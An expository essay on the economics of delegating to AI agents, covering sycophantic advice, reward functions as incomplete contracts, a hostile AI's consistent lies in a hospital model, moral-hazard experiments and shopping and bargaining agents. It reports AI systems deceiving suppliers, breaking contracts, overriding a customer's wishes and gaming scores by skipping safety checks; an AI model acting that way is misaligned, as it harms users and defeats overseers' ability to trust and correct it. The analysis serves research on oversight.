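Slanted advice can be worthless, as in the product example, depending on how slanted it is and how well users allow for the slant. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 people a selection of 30 decisions, including investing, saving and sharing money. Participants said which way they were leaning, either talked to a chatbot or did not, and then chose. On average, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the participant's initial leaning.

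The chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct solution. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had expected it to push these people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect the slant and discount it. In the product example, this corresponds to a q below 1, where one-sided advice still has some value. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic narrowed the gap less, and participants found it less useful.

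The shoppers advised by the model trained on immediate ratings did much worse. One plausible reason is that people can discount a one-sided selection of arguments, but not a false statement about a feature they cannot check.

### The limits of the game

Because the user acts last in the advice game, a rational user can ignore the AI and lose only the cost of the conversation. The shoppers could likewise have guaranteed a payoff of 0 by buying nothing, yet those advised by the first model averaged −0.16, so being able to ignore advice protects people only if they can tell when they should.

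The assumption that the AI's reward depends only on the conversation fits a model trained on ratings collected when a chat ends. It excludes advisers with a stake in what the user does afterwards, including hostile ones. The game also has only one adviser, so the user cannot compare answers from competitors.

Agents trained on task outcomes depart from both assumptions, because they act directly instead of advising, and persuasive words earn them no reward unless they change the result. If an agent bought products for the user and its reward was the user's true payoff, it would buy B only when both features were good. But the user can no longer stop a bad purchase, and the check that determines the reward may be faulty. If the check accepted any product with at least one good feature, the agent could buy B in three cases out of four, and the user would again gain nothing on average.

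Rewarding outcomes does not necessarily remove flattery from conversation either. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 percentage points, in its last stage of training, which rewarded answers that a program could verify. That reward gives a model no evident reason to share a user's political or philosophical views, so an economist working only from that objective would not have predicted the rise.

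## Delegating to a model with hidden preferences or hidden effort

When a model buys or sells on someone's behalf, that person no longer reviews each choice before it takes effect. Economists have long studied this problem with human agents. The principal may not know what the agent wants (a form of adverse selection) or may not see how the agent works (moral hazard). With people, the usual remedy is a contract, which has much in common with a reward function.

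### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from an ideal, the complete contingent contract. This enforceable agreement specifies the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, so that the agent always does best by doing what the principal wants. In practice, nobody can write one. Even a simple contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

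Reward functions have similar gaps. A program that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game learned to circle the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and trace them to the same causes as gaps in contracts. Designers cannot foresee every circumstance, and covering those they do foresee takes time and money. Engineers leave out of rewards what they do not yet know how to make a system learn, much as people writing contracts leave out what a court could not verify. People also leave some gaps on purpose, expecting to fill them when they know more.

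When part of a job is hard to reward, that affects how strongly the principal should reward the rest. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can then be better than a bonus. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. It is easy to reward a car for arriving quickly but difficult to reward it for accommodating other drivers, so engineers may do best to make the reward for speed weaker than they could. The vending-machine models, scored only on their final bank balance, deceived suppliers, which illustrates the danger of rewarding only what is easy to measure.

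Another remedy economists have for incomplete contracts is to sell the business to the agent. An owner collects all the profit and so has a reason to make good decisions that no contract mentions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an equivalent for AI, rewarding a system on the wider results of its work. A program that tags photographs on a social network might also be rewarded according to the network's size, its advertising revenue and any bad publicity. This would penalise an offensive tag that nobody had thought to prohibit, but it would miss any harm that didn't affect those figures.

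### What changes when the agent is not a person

Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and someone later puts a vase in its path. If the reward counts only boxes, the robot will knock the vase over. A human worker with an equally brief contract would walk around it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that the human contract has implied terms, which come from law and custom. A worker who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel guilty.

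They conjecture that any robust way of aligning AI will also have to draw on norms outside the reward. A fixed list of values would not be enough, because the right action depends on the setting. If the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, breaking the vase may be acceptable, unless the patients regard the vase as sacred.

A language model has an advantage over the robot because its training text contains much about vases, manners and contract law, but it may still not follow the norms it knows. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had language models negotiate contracts in ordinary language and then carry them out. The models left out contingencies they could easily have described, and their contracts were worth less than those of a simple program that made concessions by rule. They also broke contracts when it was convenient. The paper concludes that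 an economy of such agents will need real institutional incentives to make them comply.

It is hard to say what those incentives would be. A model has no household to support and will not look for another job if its owner stops using it. A bad reputation may drive away its developer's customers, but it changes the model only if the developer retrains it. Kolt (2026) warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might work poorly on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

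Developers do have some advantages over employers. Hadfield and Koh note that people can, in principle, choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a human agent's. A company can also test a model thousands of times before adopting it. *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) matches such practices to the standard remedies for hidden information. Running benchmarks and adversarial prompts is screening, in which the principal investigates the agent. The agent's side can also volunteer information, which is called signalling, by publishing a model card that describes the model's properties and limits.

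Screening matters because a model can have preferences of its own. Phelps's *From Social Brains to Agent Societies* describes a 2023 experiment in which a model's built-in corporate values overrode a customer's wishes, though less when someone would see the model's explanation. Screening is imperfect, so a principal may still have to decide how much to rely on an agent whose aims are uncertain.

### How much to tell an AI that may be hostile

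*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses this decision with the example of a hospital choosing whom to treat. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient needs treatment and −1 if not, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. Past records show what share of patients need treatment but not which ones. The hospital can let the AI use a further attribute of each patient, such as the timing of irregular heartbeats, but the hospital does not know how that attribute relates to need.

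The AI then reports how many patients with and without the attribute need treatment. The hospital treats any group in which at least half the patients need it, according to the report. A helpful AI reports truthfully, while a hostile one can lie, but its figures have to add up to the share in the records or the hospital would notice.

Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the attribute divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI says so, and the hospital gets a payoff of 0.4. In the worst case, the attribute is just as informative, but the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the lie is consistent with the records. The hospital treats the whole larger group, none of whom needs it, and gets −0.6. If it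 had told the AI nothing, it would have treated nobody and got 0.

If the hospital gives the best case a weight of w and the worst case 1 − w, full disclosure is worth

0.4w − 0.6(1 − w) = w − 0.6.

Full trust therefore beats no disclosure only if w is above 0.6.

The hospital can also disclose an attribute that only a few patients have, say 10% of them. A hostile AI can cause those 10% to receive treatment they do not need, but it cannot do the same to the other 90%. For them, it would have to report that at least half needed treatment. That is at least 45% of all patients, and the records show only 40%. This limit on the damage holds as long as fewer than 20% of patients have the attribute. At exactly 20%, half of the remaining patients make up 40% of the total, so the false report would match the records.

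| What the AI can use | Best case | Worst case | Best option when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Below 1/2 |
| An attribute of just under 20% of patients | 0.2 | −0.2 | Between 1/2 and 2/3 |
| An attribute of 40% of patients | 0.4 | −0.6 | Above 2/3 |

So although full trust beats no disclosure once w passes 0.6, it is the best of the three options only above two-thirds.

When close to half of all patients need treatment, a hostile AI has more ways to lie, and the safe group shrinks. If 48% need treatment, the safe group has to be smaller than 4%. When fewer than a third need treatment, the AI can never get the larger group treated, and full trust is best whenever w is above one half.

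The weight w is not simply the probability that the AI is helpful, because both extreme cases assume that the attribute predicts need perfectly. If the attribute were unrelated to need, a helpful AI would add nothing, and the loss from the same lie about the larger group would be 0.12 instead of 0.6, because 40% of the patients treated would need treatment.

The assumption that the AI is wholly hostile is also extreme. The office shopkeeper that gave away discounts had aims that differed from its owner's but were not the opposite, so the worst case exaggerates the danger from an agent like that. Fudenberg and Liang leave such partial alignment to future work. The cap is still useful in practice, because it depends only on how many decisions the AI can influence and on records that the AI cannot alter. Other economists have proposed mixing tests with real tasks. A misaligned AI that cannot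 tell them apart must then either reveal itself or behave well throughout.

### Delegating every decision or only some

The hospital delegates one kind of decision. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines what would be required to delegate every decision, assuming that the principal and the agent both maximise expected utility.

If a principal and an agent share the same values, the principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision if and only if she totally trusts the agent's beliefs. Total trust means that, for any quantity and any threshold t, if she learned that the agent expected the quantity to be at least t, she would also expect it to be at least t. For example, if a shop owner who totally trusts a model learned that it expected a new product to earn at least $500 a month, she would expect at least $500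 too.

If the owner's and the model's values may differ, delegating everything also requires the model to be almost perfectly aligned. Whenever the owner would prefer one act to another after learning exactly what the model believes and wants, the model must prefer it too. A single disagreement rules out delegating everything, because the model could then face a choice between those two acts.

Delegating only some decisions requires much less. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and will be offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Her agent will put the chance at either 60% or 40%. She believes the agent is underconfident and thinks it always rains when the agent says 60% and never when the agent says 40%. If the ticket costs $0.50, the agent buys it only when rain is coming. Delegating is then worth $0.25 on average, while choosing for herself is worth nothing. At prices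 below $0.40 or above $0.60, the agent does what she would have done anyway, so she never loses by delegating.

They still disagree about some tickets. If the agent forecasts a 60% chance of rain, she would be certain of rain and want to buy a ticket at $0.90, but the agent would refuse. This disagreement rules out total trust but gives her no reason to make the decision herself.

An agent with different values can also be worth using if it is better informed or can do more. People hire financial advisers despite their fees. Suppose an owner has time to negotiate with five suppliers a week and saves $40 each time. A model that unduly favours one marketplace saves only $15 each time, but it can negotiate with 50 suppliers a week, so it saves $750 instead of $200.

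Greater reach can also make delegation worse, because the model may face decisions the principal would never have faced, such as high-stakes negotiations with other automated systems. The principal therefore has to compare the decisions she would face with those the model would face, as well as how well each would handle them. Herrmann and colleagues provide a way to make that comparison, but it requires estimates of the model's accuracy, values and range of action.

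### The incentive to make an effort

Even an agent with known preferences may do less work than the principal wants. Suppose effort costs the agent c and raises the chance of success from p_L to p_H. The principal can see whether the work succeeded but not how hard the agent tried, and pays a bonus b for success. The agent will make the effort only if doing so gives at least as much expected utility as not doing so. For an agent that cares only about average pay minus effort, this means

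p_H × b − c ≥ p_L × b, or b ≥ c / (p_H − p_L).

The incentive constraint requires that effort raise the agent's expected pay by at least what the effort costs. A fixed wage cannot satisfy it, because the agent gets the same pay with or without effort. If effort costs 10 and raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%, the bonus for success must be at least 40. With a bonus of 40, the agent's expected pay is 30, or 20 more than the cost of the effort. Economists call this surplus an agency rent. The essay *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* argues that the size of such rents is crucial to how much influence AI systems could gain, since rents would make them rich.

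For a language model, effort can mean how many tokens it generates or how many facts it checks. Rauba and colleagues note that a model supervising others may not see everything they have read, and that they may reveal only part of their reasoning. The supervisor then has to judge their effort mainly from their answers.

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) adds a choice of technology. The agent secretly chooses which language model to use and how large a token budget to give it, and the principal pays the agent a share of the value produced. Suppose a small model costs 1 to run and produces work worth 6, while a large one costs 3 and produces work worth 12. An agent that receives a share s earns 6s − 1 with the small model and 12s − 3 with the large one, so it switches to the large model once s exceeds one-third. The principal then keeps about 8. A share of one-sixth,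 which just covers the cost of the small model, would leave the principal with 5.

Sreenivas and Larson derive a threshold of this kind for the general case, in which quality rises with effort but eventually levels off, and calibrate their theory with pairs of open-weight models on two question-answering benchmarks. Principals and agents that learned by trial and error came close to the predicted contract and response. These learners were bandit algorithms, simple programs that repeat actions that have earned high rewards, so the result does not show that a language model would respond to the same contract described in a prompt.

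### Paying to warn a partner

Malenfant (2026) builds on Holmström's theory of teams to test language models directly in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. When team members share what they produce, each bears the whole burden of their own effort but receives only part of the benefit, so they may skip work that would be worthwhile for the team.

In Malenfant's game, each of two agents chooses an option in its own case. One option in each case is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which, by making a query. Querying lowers the querying agent's payoff by k and also means giving up 0.35 points it could have earned by answering an easy question. An agent that queries can post a warning before both make their final choices.

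In the main experiment, a scripted partner ensured that the team succeeded if the tested model queried and failed otherwise. Success was worth 1 point in total, and the tested model received a share α. Its private gain from querying was therefore

α − 0.35 − k,

so a self-interested model should query only if α is above 0.35 + k. If k is 0.10, the threshold is 0.45. With a share of 0.40, querying would cost the model 0.45 points and bring it only 0.40, even though the team as a whole would gain 0.55.

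Malenfant gave five models 3,015 decisions each, with nine different query costs. Three of the models switched between querying and not querying close to the predicted threshold. The table shows how often they queried when querying would lose them 0.05 points, make no difference, or gain them 0.05 points.

| Model | Loses 0.05 | No difference | Gains 0.05 | Average error in threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
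| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 68.9% | 100.0% | 0.013 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.030 |

The other two, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5, queried more than half the time in every condition, so they had no measurable threshold. Raising the share from low to high increased Muse's query rate by 23.1 percentage points and Fable's by only 4.7.

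All five models could identify which action paid them more at least 99.7% of the time, so misunderstanding does not explain these differences. Yet Fable queried in 97.9% of the decisions where querying lowered its payoff, and Opus in 46.3%. Their explanations sometimes mentioned the loss and put keeping the partner from an unsafe choice first. Opus's overall rate is much higher than its 14.8% just below the threshold, so it must have queried more often in some cases where the loss was larger. The threshold therefore describes its behaviour only near the point of indifference.

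In a fuller version of the game, the models played without scripted partners. If both agents query and pass on what they learn, each ends up with 0.65 − k, compared with 0.35 if both answer their easy questions, so both gain from cooperating up to a cost of 0.30. But an agent whose partner queries can answer its own easy question, use the partner's warning and earn 0.50, so cooperation is a Nash equilibrium only up to a cost of 0.15. At a cost of 0.30, GPT-5.6 Sol still queried 70% of the time, much more than self-interest would predict. Fable, which had almost always queried with a scripted partner, did so only 5.6% of the time at a cost of 0.15. Using one version of the game to estimate a model's willingness to make an effort would have given a badly wrong prediction for the other.

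Malenfant also let models rewrite their own instructions to raise their scores. Muse's team success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its querying fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The option with the highest visible value was always unsafe, so Muse learned to get the result the score rewarded by choosing the next best option without checking. When Malenfant removed that pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, to zero. A training method that compared otherwise identical cases with different hidden dangers restored querying, and Muse then succeeded every time under all three patterns.

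### Incentive, trust and bonus contracts

Malenfant's game fixes the payoffs in advance. In real employment, the principal also chooses the form of the contract, and unenforceable promises can matter. *Fairness and Contract Design* (Fehr, Klein and Schmidt, 2005) compared three forms in experiments with people. An incentive contract ties pay explicitly to performance. Under a trust contract, the principal pays a generous wage in advance and relies on the agent to work well in return. Under a bonus contract, the principal announces a reward for good work but is free not to pay it.

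If everyone cared only about money, trust and bonus contracts would both fail. An agent who already had the wage would make no effort, and a principal who already had the work would not pay the bonus, so the agent would not work for it. Fehr and colleagues found that when some of the players were fair-minded, bonus contracts worked better than incentive contracts, but trust contracts worked worse.

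Kirshner, Pan and Wu applied these contract forms to language models in *The AI Agent's Dilemma* (2025), which Malenfant cites. Ross and colleagues found stronger guilt in models than in people. If that carries over to employment, models should make more effort than people after a generous wage, and trust contracts might work better with them. But models in Cook and colleagues' dictator game became less generous when the story around the game changed, and an employment contract could have a similar effect.

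### Whether pay can motivate a model

A model can't use the points it earns in these experiments for anything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge an apparent problem with the comparison to employment. A human worker already has a utility function and needs a reason to put the principal's interests first, whereas an AI's designer chooses its goal, so it is not obvious why the AI would need any incentive.

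They answer that training uses the reward as written, which may differ from what the designer wants. When they differ, actions that score well can make the designer worse off, and the designer's corrections can lower the score. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such a system weakly strategic, even if it doesn't want money or plan to deceive anyone. The program in the boat race had no use for points outside the game, but points still determined what it learned.

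During training, a score can take the place of pay. An employer who has to offer a bonus of 40 gives up a rent of 20, but a developer can award 40 points or 4,000 without giving up anything. The incentive constraint is therefore easy to satisfy if the score measures the right thing, but measurement is the developer's main difficulty, as Muse's shortcut shows.

After training, a bonus is only words in a prompt, like the shopkeeper's commission, and Malenfant found that models respond differently to such words. Sol and Nemotron followed the stated payoffs closely, while Fable understood them but mostly ignored them in the scripted game. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it, and proposes measuring how much an agent's behaviour changes with the terms. It also treats an agent's memory, reputation and length of service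 as terms that a contract could change, but these too would motivate only an agent that responds to them.

The penalty for effort in Malenfant's game was also part of the instructions. The experiment therefore shows that some models will withhold effort when told that it loses them points, but not that they would do so without being told. Training could discourage effort without such instructions if it penalised long answers. A model might then learn to check its work less wherever the grader could not tell the difference.

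*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) treats the provider, the company that runs the model, as the agent whose actions are hidden. A customer with a monthly subscription may be unable to tell whether the provider has substituted a cheaper model, and a provider that also advises the customer on how much service to buy has more opportunities to cheat. The paper derives contracts that tie payment to evidence about the provider's actions as it accumulates, and that evidence can also determine when the contract ends. Such a contract can work even if the model has no use for pay, because the provider does, and the provider chooses which model to run and how much computing time to give it.

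## Models that buy and bargain on people's behalf

A model's mistakes mostly affect the person it shops for, but when many people shop through models, the models' choices also change the prices that everyone pays. Hadfield and Koh therefore distinguish two effects of the gap between what people prefer and what their agents buy: people may get a worse basket of goods at given prices, and prices may stop reflecting what people want.

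### A worse basket and a distorted price

Suppose 1,000 shoppers each have $100 to spend on food and books. Each values a basket at the square root of (units of food × units of books), so each does best by spending half the money on each good. The shops have 50,000 units of each good. If every shopper's agent buys what the shopper wants, both goods sell for $1 a unit and each shopper gets a basket worth 50.

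Suppose one agent spends $70 on food and $30 on books. A single shopper barely moves prices, so the basket is worth √(70 × 30), or about 45.8, which leaves the owner as badly off as if they had lost about $8. Small errors do much less damage. An agent that spent $52 and $48 would cost its owner only about 8 cents.

If half the shoppers use agents with the 70–30 error, total spending on food rises to $60,000. Food then costs $1.20 and books $0.80. A newcomer who wanted only food would pay 20% more because of other people's agents. Publishers would have a reason to print fewer books even though nobody's tastes had changed.

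If half of the agents lean towards food and the other half lean equally towards books, their errors cancel out and both prices return to $1. But every owner still has a basket worth only 45.8 because of their own agent's error.

How well errors cancel depends on how closely they are related. If each agent's spending share is typically off by σ, and any two agents' errors have correlation ρ, the average error across n agents has variance

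σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If each shopper's agent is typically off by 20 percentage points and the errors are independent, the average across shoppers is typically off by 2 points for 100 shoppers and 0.2 points for 10,000. If the errors have a correlation of just 0.04, the average is typically off by at least 4 points, however many people shop. Agents that run on the same model can easily have errors this correlated.

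### How agents' choices add up to demand

A demand curve shows how many buyers would pay at least a given price. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, point out that when agents do the buying, the curve reflects what the agents are willing to pay, not what their owners would have paid. They expect agents to be more alike than people are, because leading models learn from overlapping text, have similar designs and tend to reproduce average patterns.

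Buyers can be worse off when their agents all assign a product the same value, even if that value is right on average. Suppose 100 people value a lamp at amounts spread evenly between $5 and $15, and a single seller can make lamps at no cost. The seller does best by charging $7.50, which sells 75 lamps and leaves the buyers with a total gain of about $281. If every agent instead values the lamp at the average, $10, the seller can charge $10 and sell all 100, leaving the buyers as a group with no gain.

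*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* is a conceptual paper and reports no new experiments. Reusens and colleagues note that variety could return if people used different models or gave their agents detailed profiles, although models don't follow profiles reliably, especially those with uncommon preferences.

### Biased choices that lower prices

The lamp seller charged more because the agents' errors removed the reason to keep the price low, but other kinds of error can give a seller a reason to cut the price. *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) studies persuasive advertising that raises chosen buyers' willingness to pay by chosen amounts. Hadfield and Koh apply the result to agents that make purchases.

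Suppose 120 people value a product at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $12, and one seller again produces at no cost. If agents buy only when the product is worth its price, the seller charges $6, sells 60 units and earns $360. The buyers gain $180 in total.

Now suppose the agents treat every buyer whose true value is between $2 and $3.60 as if it were $3.60. At that price the seller sells 100 units and again earns $360, so a slightly stronger distortion would make the lower price more profitable. The 100 buyers value the product at $7 on average and gain $340 in total. Sixteen of them lose a total of $12.80 because the product is worth less to them than its price. The others gain much more from the price cut.

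The distortion works because the extra buyers disappear as soon as the price goes above $3.60. In Dai and Koh's example, where values run from 0 to 1 and shifting them is costly, the plan that is best for consumers lowers the price from 0.5 to about 0.27, while the plan that is best for the seller's profit raises it to about 0.82. There is no reason to expect an agent's accidental errors to take the form that helps buyers, and a seller who can influence the agent will prefer errors that raise its profit.

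Some evidence suggests that commercial influence over a model can work. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cites two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people, who chose randomly sponsored e-books substantially more often when a chatbot tried to persuade them than with ordinary search placement. The researchers found no significant fall in how often people preferred keeping their book to receiving $1.

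Ichihashi and Smolin (2023), in *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Recommendations*, consider an agent whose product recommendations can depend on the price. If the agent knows the seller's cost, it can choose to recommend the product only when the price equals that cost, so the seller has to charge cost or sell nothing.

If the agent does not know the seller's cost, it faces a trade-off, since too strict a rule will block worthwhile purchases. In Ichihashi and Smolin's example, the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v are each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the agent recommends the product whenever v exceeds the price, the seller charges (1 + c)/2. The buyer does best if the agent recommends the product only when the price is at most (1 + v)/4.

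At a price of 0.30, this rule recommends the product to anyone who values it at 0.20 or more, including some who value it at less than the price. At 0.45, it recommends the product only to those who value it at 0.80 or more, so people who value it between 0.45 and 0.80 miss a good purchase. Sellers respond by charging (1 + 2c)/4, which is 0.25 less than before. A seller with a cost of 0.10, for example, cuts the price from 0.55 to 0.30, and the chance of a sale rises from 45% to 80%. Sellers with costs above 0.5 stop trading. Averaged over all costs, the buyer's gain doubles from 1/24 to 1/12, and the seller's profit falls from 1/12 to 1/24.

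This strategy requires an agent that will sometimes refuse a purchase its owner would benefit from. An agent trained on how well each purchase turned out would learn to buy whenever the value exceeded the price, and sellers would go on charging the higher price. Where a shop charges everyone the same price, one user's refusals would not change it, so many agents have to follow the strategy and sellers have to know that they do. A widely used model could supply enough such agents, because copies of the same model tend to act alike, which is also why their errors do not cancel.

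A platform can also influence prices through its choice of which products to show each consumer, even if that choice doesn't depend on prices. In *How to Mismatch Consumers*, Li (2026) considers a monopolist whose customers value its product at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1. Hiding the product from those who value it between 0.65 and 0.75 lowers the seller's most profitable price from 0.50 to 0.45. Consumers' total gain rises slightly, from 0.125 to about 0.126. With two competing sellers, the best policy shows some consumers only the product they like less, and consumers' total gain is about 41% higher than if everyone saw both.

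### What shopping agents choose

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues measured how agents' choices depart from what price and quality would predict. They showed models a mock shop page with eight products in two rows of four, based on real Amazon listings, and asked them to choose one for a typical person. For each of eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, they generated 500 pages, randomising the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges.

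They then fitted the logit choice rule. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.06 to a product's utility, which multiplies the odds of the model choosing it by about 2.9. A product that the model chose 10% of the time without the badge would be chosen 24.3% of the time with it. The table shows the same calculation for all three models.

| Change to a product chosen 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
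|---|---|---|---|
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

All three models favoured lower prices and higher ratings, and their sensitivity to price was broadly similar to published estimates for human shoppers. But for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product to the top row offset roughly a doubling of its price. Unlike the helpful distortion in Dai and Koh's theory, this lets a seller in a good position charge more without losing sales. The penalty for the "Sponsored" tag was small by comparison, so an advertisement that buys a place in the top row could still pay for itself.

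GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and strong position effects remained when they received a plain text list instead of a web page. Also telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, but some position bias remained.

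Allouah and colleagues also ran tests with one right answer. When one product was 1% cheaper than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%. GPT-4.1 missed slightly cheaper products about 9% of the time. Such a mistake costs the buyer very little, but it means that a seller who cuts the price by 1% wins fewer customers than standard theory predicts, and so has less reason to cut it.

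Market shares differed between models even when the products were the same. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, and the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands never sold. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and market shares changed substantially. A seller could therefore suddenly lose customers even if its products and people's tastes stayed the same.

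Sellers can also adapt their listings to the agents. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description without inventing features, which raised that product's market share by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a mousepad's share by 21.8 points.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make fewer of the simple mistakes. The default instructions also contained no personal preferences, so most of the results describe how an agent acts when its owner has given it almost no information.

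### Searching with an imperfect stand-in

Owners may leave much out when they explain their preferences to an agent, especially when they are looking for a home, an employee or a partner. In *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, Liang (2025) asks whether an agent's ability to search a huge number of candidates makes up for its imperfect knowledge of them and of its owner.

In Liang's model, each person is a point in a space with one dimension per trait, and a closer match is better. Someone can meet m random people and choose the closest, or join a platform that compares AI clones of people, which contain random errors.

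Suppose only one trait matters, the searcher is at 0, and everyone else is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The closest of m people met in person is 1/(m + 1) away on average. If the errors in the clones have a standard deviation of 0.05, a platform with unlimited candidates can at best find someone whose clone exactly matches the searcher's, and that person is still about 0.0564 away on average. The average is 0.0588 for sixteen meetings and 0.0556 for seventeen, so seventeen meetings find a closer match on average than an unlimited platform does.

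Two meetings suffice when enough traits matter. In a simulation with noisier clones and 10,000 candidates, they sufficed once about 150 traits mattered. This is because random points in many dimensions are almost all far apart and at similar distances, so errors in the clones increasingly determine which pair looks closest.

The advantage of meeting people is tiny in that case. With 150 traits, one random person is on average 0.993 away and the better of two is 0.990 away, so neither method finds a close match. The result also holds only if all the traits matter and no small group of them predicts the rest. Choosing a simple product such as a toaster would rarely involve 150 independent traits. For any fixed number of traits, making the clones more accurate brings the platform's best match as close as one likes, whereas adding candidates eventually stops helping.

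The platform can also treat people unequally. Liang shows that if the platform has better data on one of two otherwise identical groups and there are many candidates, it matches a searcher from that group with someone in the same group more than half the time. That share approaches 100% as the number of traits grows.

### Choosing an agent's preferences before it bargains

When a price is negotiable, the owner can also decide how much weight the agent should give to reaching a deal. Hadfield and Koh suggest modelling this as a preference selection game, in which people first choose their agents' reward functions and the agents then bargain.

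Suppose a seller would accept as little as $100 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $200, so a sale creates a surplus of $100. Each gives an agent a price limit. If those limits allow a deal, the agents settle halfway between them.

| Least the seller's agent accepts | Most the buyer's agent pays | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $200 | $150 | $50 | $50 |
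| $140 | $200 | $170 | $70 | $30 |
| $140 | $160 | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| $160 | $140 | No deal | $0 | $0 |

As long as a deal remains possible, each dollar by which an owner toughens their agent's limit moves the price 50 cents in that owner's favour, whatever limit the other owner has chosen. Both owners therefore have a reason to toughen their agents until the two limits meet. At that point neither can gain by changing alone, because a softer limit would worsen their price and a tougher one would prevent the sale. But the limits could meet at any price from $100 to $200, and owners who choose separately don't know which price the other has in mind. If both demand too much, they lose the whole $100 they could have shared, which is the danger Hadfield and Koh call a "race to the bottom".

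The idea that a person can gain by delegating to someone with different incentives goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. AI agents make this easier, because their preferences are easier to choose than a human negotiator's. A tough agent helps only if the other side learns it is tough and believes the owner will not step in. An owner who always rescues a failed negotiation still makes the sale, but loses the benefit of having a tough agent.

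### Agents that negotiate for people

In experiments, differences in ability between agents have affected prices even when nobody deliberately chose a tougher agent. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had one model act as buyer and another as seller to negotiate the prices of real consumer products. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that weaker selling agents made up to 14% less profit than sellers in negotiations between equally capable agents.

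Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents traded employees' real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told a model what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then negotiated without consulting them again. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once but carried out the deals from only one, in which every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Those agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

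In two of the other markets, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the average price of about $20. Anthropic cautions that the estimates cover only completed deals and may overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

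If both sides have the stronger model, the two price effects almost cancel and prices hardly change. Each person still has a reason to want the stronger model, because it is worth about $2.50 a deal against a given opponent.

People with the weaker model, Haiku, did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for deals made by Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Customers who cannot tell that their agent bargains badly are unlikely to replace it.

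The agents' instructions mattered less than Anthropic expected. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had given higher asking prices in their interviews. Buyers who asked for it did not pay significantly less. This fits the bicycle example, where a different limit changes the price but a harsher tone does not. However, a trial with 69 colleagues could have missed a modest effect.

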